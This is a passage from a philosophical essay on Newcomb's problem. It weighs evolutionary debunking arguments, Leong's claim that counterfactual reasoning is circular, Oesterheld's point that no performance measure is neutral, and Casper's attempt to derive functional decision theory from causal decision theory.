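Another feature of Newcomb's problem, that the choice has no further consequences once the player has collected her money, was probably much rarer among our ancestors. A neighbour who finds that somebody has eaten the food they were supposed to leave will remember it, and may tell others. An ancestor who cared only about the effects of her acts would therefore often have repaid the gift anyway, to protect her reputation. Selection could hardly have favoured people who honoured a past forecast over people who were thinking about the next one. So the objection seems partly right, because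 even if our ancestors read one another well, the forecast was rarely all that mattered.

### The parallel with punishment

An evolutionary explanation that discredits one intuition may discredit its rival too. Moral philosophers have argued about this problem since Joshua Greene and Peter Singer used evolution to attack intuitions that conflict with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. One such intuition is that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when punishing them does no good. Greene replies that people would feel this whether or not it were true, because the feeling helped their ancestors cooperate.

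*The Evolution of Retribution* (Wiegman 2017) explains the usual objection that this argument proves too much. The belief that pain is bad has a similar origin, and consequentialists need that belief. Someone who dismissed the intuition favoring a fixed past merely because it was useful to our ancestors would also have to dismiss the intuition favoring lawful histories, and perhaps their trust in memory.

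Wiegman tries to debunk the intuition about punishment without debunking everything else. He illustrates how this intuition could have evolved with an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which anonymous groups of four played an investment game. Each player had 20 units, and every unit invested returned 0.4 units to each member of the group, so investing helped the group but cost the investor. By the sixth round, 58.9% of players invested nothing. When players could also spend 1 unit to take 3 away from somebody else, 38.9% invested everything in the sixth round. Players still punished freeloaders in the last round, when there were no later rounds to benefit, and many reported anger at them.

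On Wiegman's account, anger makes people value punishment for its own sake, and selection favoured anger because punishment deters freeloaders. The intuition that punishment has value apart from its results is therefore not good evidence that it does. This argument doesn't undermine the belief that pain is bad, because that belief doesn't involve value apart from results.

He compares this with a version of Pinocchio whom Geppetto builds to look scrawny. Geppetto expects boys to bully Pinocchio, so he gives him an urge to resist even when resisting will leave him worse off. Bullies will then learn to leave him alone. Pinocchio comes to believe that resisting is valuable whatever its results. If he learns why he has the urge, he should give up that belief, but he could reasonably go on resisting.

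For Newcomb's problem, we would need a similar mismatch between what people believe and why selection favoured believing it. The basic habits don't seem to involve one. Keeping the past fixed was useful because acts don't change the past, and looking for the signs that precede an act was useful because acts have causes.

A one-boxer could challenge a stronger belief, that taking both boxes is right even though people disposed to do it end up poorer. If the habit behind this belief spread because people who had it did better, its success is poor evidence that doing better is irrelevant. The two-boxer can answer that CDT, unlike a theory of deserved punishment, judges acts entirely by their consequences. She thinks the extra $1,000 is the consequence of taking both boxes, and the million isn't a consequence of anything she does now.

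She can also turn the comparison with Pinocchio around. Suppose people feel they ought to leave the $1,000, and they feel this because loyalty made their ancestors trustworthy. Wiegman distinguishes a standard of rightness from a decision procedure, which is a rule worth following because of what following it achieves. A two-boxer could accept loyalty as a good procedure for daily life and still deny that it is the standard for judging an act. Both sides can therefore use selective debunking, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

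### Leong's circle

The evolutionary explanation also relies on counterfactuals. Saying that a habit spread *because* it helped means, roughly, that the animals would have left fewer descendants without it. If we then use the explanation to decide how to construct counterfactuals, we have assumed part of the answer.

In the neighbour example, if we imagine an ancestor eating her own food while the neighbour's gift stays as it was, repaying left her 1 unit worse off. If we imagine her without the disposition to repay, the neighbour would have read her differently, and the disposition left her 5 units better off on average. Causal decision theorists accept both figures, because she had the disposition before the neighbour read her. But they think only the first comparison matters to someone deciding whether to repay.

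In 2021 Leong argued that the circle is unavoidable, because we can justify counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. He approached this by asking why agents don't construct "crazy" counterfactuals. Someone could, for instance, expect the world to explode if he published a blog post. Leong's reasoning goes as follows:

1. People avoid such counterfactuals because planning with them would lead to worse results.
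2. "Worse" involves a comparison. We have to imagine agents who plan in different ways and see how each does across some range of possible worlds.
3. The range can't be just anything, such as our world plus one with unicorns and fountains of gold. An agent who planned for only those two would do badly.
4. But to say that this agent would do badly, we have to imagine how it fares across some range of possible worlds, and we still haven't said which worlds belong in the range.

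Leong adds that agents will usually conclude that those who plan with the range they themselves started with do best. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who compares worlds with the same money in the box finds that two-boxers do better, while one who compares consistent worlds finds that one-boxers do.

A related circularity arises in academic philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Lange analyses laws of nature through a counterfactual notion of stability, while Tim Maudlin analyses counterfactuals through laws. Each analysis may be defensible, but anyone who accepted both would be explaining counterfactuals in terms of counterfactuals.

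Leong doesn't think circularity is fatal. Drawing on an essay by Yudkowsky, he suggests that circular justification may be no worse than reaching a point where no justification is possible. He compares his view to Immanuel Kant's idea that the mind supplies the framework in which we understand the world. Unlike Kant, he allows evidence to change the framework, as relativity changed our ideas of space and time. He admits he can't see how to get from this to a concrete theory of counterfactuals.

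### What actually reproduced

One way to escape the circle is to appeal only to history, as *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* does. Some organisms left more descendants than others, and this is a fact about the actual world, whatever might have happened instead. We can then say that agents who reason causally replicated more and became common, rather than that agents do better by reasoning causally. This is true even if causal reasoning was only a side effect of whatever made them successful.

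The reply works if we only want to know which habits became common. But a gene can become common because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome. To learn anything about how to choose, we need to know whether a habit contributed to its carriers' success, and to say that it did, we have to use the word "because" again. tailcalled concedes something like this, writing that the causal description is more enlightening and that "perhaps here Chris_Leong's circularity sneaks back a bit".

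Leong sees no conflict between the circularity and the evolutionary grounding. He told tailcalled that he accepted both, and he had already written in his 2021 argument that evolution keeps counterfactuals from being purely a human invention. He seems right that the two are compatible. Biologists use their eyes to study how eyes evolved, and this circularity doesn't make their results worthless. They can do this because observers with different eyes mostly agree about the fossils. But one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about every fossil and birth and still disagree about what an ancestor would have gained by acting differently.

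### The $1,000 prize

In January 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that counterfactuals can be understood only from within a counterfactual perspective. Entrants could argue for or against it, and he judged the entries himself. The winner, tailcalled, was partly critical of the idea.

Several readers thought Pearl had already solved the problem. To show that counterfactuals weren't circular, one entrant explained step by step how to compute them using only prediction and intervention. Leong replied that both ideas seem to bring in alternatives, since a prediction involves imagining different outcomes and an intervention is something we might or might not carry out. Another reader thought counterfactuals were circular only in the way all justification is, and that in practice we break the circle by deciding what we want to use a claim for.

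A more radical response replaced what *would* happen to an agent with what *did* happen to her "peers", a group in which everyone who takes the same action gets the same result. Suppose she has watched many people play Newcomb's game, and every one-boxer left with a million while every two-boxer left with very little. If both groups are her peers, she should take one box. This reasoning relies only on what actually happened, as does a record of which organisms reproduced.

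Leong worried that actual people never face exactly the same situation. If one player wears a yellow shirt and another a red one, we may want to say that the second would have got the same result in yellow, but that is a counterfactual. The proposal's author answered that she could judge from experience who her peers are, but accepted that she might often have no peer but herself. Even if the shirts matched, two-boxers would deny that someone with an empty box is a peer of someone with a full one, which is the dispute about comparability again.

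### No neutral test

Caspar Oesterheld argues that there may be no neutral performance measure for ranking decision theories, because choosing the measure may already require a decision theory. In a comment on tailcalled's essay, Martín Soto uses this argument against the essay's claim that one program would outperform another "in expectation".

Two imaginary tournaments show the difficulty. In both, programs play Newcomb's game against a predictor that is 99% accurate, and richer programs get more copies in the next round. In the first, the predictor examines each program before filling the box. One-boxers earn far more on average, so they take over. In the second, the predictor examines a program and fills the box, and then the organisers replace that program with one picked at random. Two-boxers earn $1,000 more on average, so they take over. Nobody disputes either result, but a one-boxer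 will say that the first tournament tests how well programs choose, while a two-boxer will say that it tests which programs receive full boxes.

Natural selection resembles the first tournament, because animals inherit their dispositions before others read them. An evolutionary argument that measured good choices by reproductive success would therefore tend to favour one-boxers wherever accurate predictors were common, but two-boxers would reject that measure.

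How well a decision theory's followers do also depends on their surroundings. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* points out that if a government tortured everyone who thought FDT was the right view, FDT would not get people the most utility. Most people would call that test unfair, but we need a reason to exclude some tests and keep others, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents do better relies on such a reason.

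Oesterheld's point doesn't make all rankings arbitrary. People who expect blog posts to blow up the world will plan badly by any measure anyone takes seriously. The measures disagree mainly when a forecast of what the agent will do affects the payoff, so the circularity doesn't affect ordinary decisions and is most troublesome in Newcomb's problem.

### Choosing source code

Stephen Casper tries to derive FDT from CDT. He argues that decision theory is about what source code an agent should run, not what to choose with some unpredictable free will. As Leong describes it in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), Casper imagines an agent outside the universe who uses CDT to pick the code for an agent inside it. The code determines both the forecast and the choice, so the outside agent expects a one-boxing program to earn far more. Casper concludes that the inside agent should follow FDT.

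CDT recommends FDT in Casper's story only because the outside agent chooses before any forecast is made. Suppose instead that a real agent can change her own code, and the predictor examines her on Monday. On Sunday, CDT recommends installing a one-boxing program, because doing so will affect Monday's forecast. On Tuesday, when the box has already been filled, CDT recommends installing a two-boxing program. An agent who had followed FDT all along would take one box in either case.

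The best code also depends on whom the agent will meet. One of Casper's readers imagined a predictor that strands people, then rescues them in return for a tenth of their income every year. It leaves followers of CDT alone because it knows they wouldn't pay once they were safe. Another predictor rescues people who are already stranded, on the same terms. Following FDT makes the agent a target for the first predictor but saves its life if it meets the second. Casper accepted that such questions are hard but regarded them as technical.

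A 2026 blog post, *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, also connects FDT with program search. It warns that a correlation between acts and states can mislead an agent if the factor that produces the correlation is absent when she takes the act herself, as in the smoking lesion problem. A search for the best program can go wrong in the same way. Whoever runs the search has to know what each program would bring about, and so needs a theory of counterfactuals first.

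### Reflective equilibrium

Leong asks why, if Casper's argument shows that CDT is a mistake, we should trust CDT's recommendation of FDT. He answers that the argument is one step in a process of *reflective equilibrium*, in which we adjust our principles and judgements until they fit together. We have to start reasoning from some position, but we may later reject it. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* he calls the move from CDT to FDT "at least a plausible way to handle circular reasoning", and says he doesn't know whether it is the best one.

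This answers the charge that the argument defeats itself. A parliament can decide by a simple majority that future decisions will need two thirds, and nobody thinks the vote undermines itself. But the defence doesn't show that everyone should end up with FDT. A causal decision theorist can hold that people should program themselves to one-box if they get the chance before the forecast, and otherwise take both boxes. Her principles and judgements are also consistent with each other. Leong himself accepted, in a discussion with Casper, that someone could resolve the inconsistencies in a different order and hold different assumptions fixed.

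In the same discussion, Leong suggested that FDT has an advantage because it recommends itself and CDT doesn't. Casper replied that no sensible theory always recommends itself, and Leong conceded the point. In Casper's example, a mind reader punishes everyone who follows a particular theory, so that theory should recommend that its followers switch to another before they meet the mind reader.

He then considered letting the outside agent use the naive idea of choice, since that agent has no past to hold fixed or to change. But this didn't satisfy him either, because someone inside the universe needs a reason to care what an agent outside it would pick. The best reason he could find was that programmers really do choose code for robots before sending them into the world, and good code is plausibly the code they would choose for a wide range of situations.

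Inherited dispositions are a little like that code, since people have them before anyone makes a forecast, so a two-boxer can give the same reply to Casper and to the evolutionary argument. She can agree that it is better to arrive at the boxes as a one-boxer, just as it would be better to arrive with a million dollars already in the box. Once she is there, neither argument gives her a reason to leave the $1,000 unless she already accepts that the best disposition determines the best act.
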